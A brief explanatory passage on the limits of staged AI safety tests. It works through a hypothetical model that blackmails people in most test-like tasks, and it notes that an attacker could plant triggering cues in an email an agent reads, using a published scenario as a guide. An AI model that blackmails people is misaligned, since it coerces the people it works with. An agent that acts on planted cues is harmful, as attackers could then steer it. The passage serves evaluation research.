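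Suppose a model blackmails someone in 80% of tasks that resemble a staged safety test, and one task in 100,000 resembles it. Those tasks would produce 8 cases of blackmail per million tasks overall. If the model also misbehaved in one in 10,000 ordinary tasks, that would add about 100 cases per million, which the test would have missed. A staged test estimates only how often the model misbehaves in tasks like the test, so even a rate of 96% is little evidence of how often it misbehaves overall.

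That calculation assumes cues turn up by chance. Someone who wants an agent to misbehave can write them deliberately, for instance in an email the agent will read, using a published scenario as a guide.
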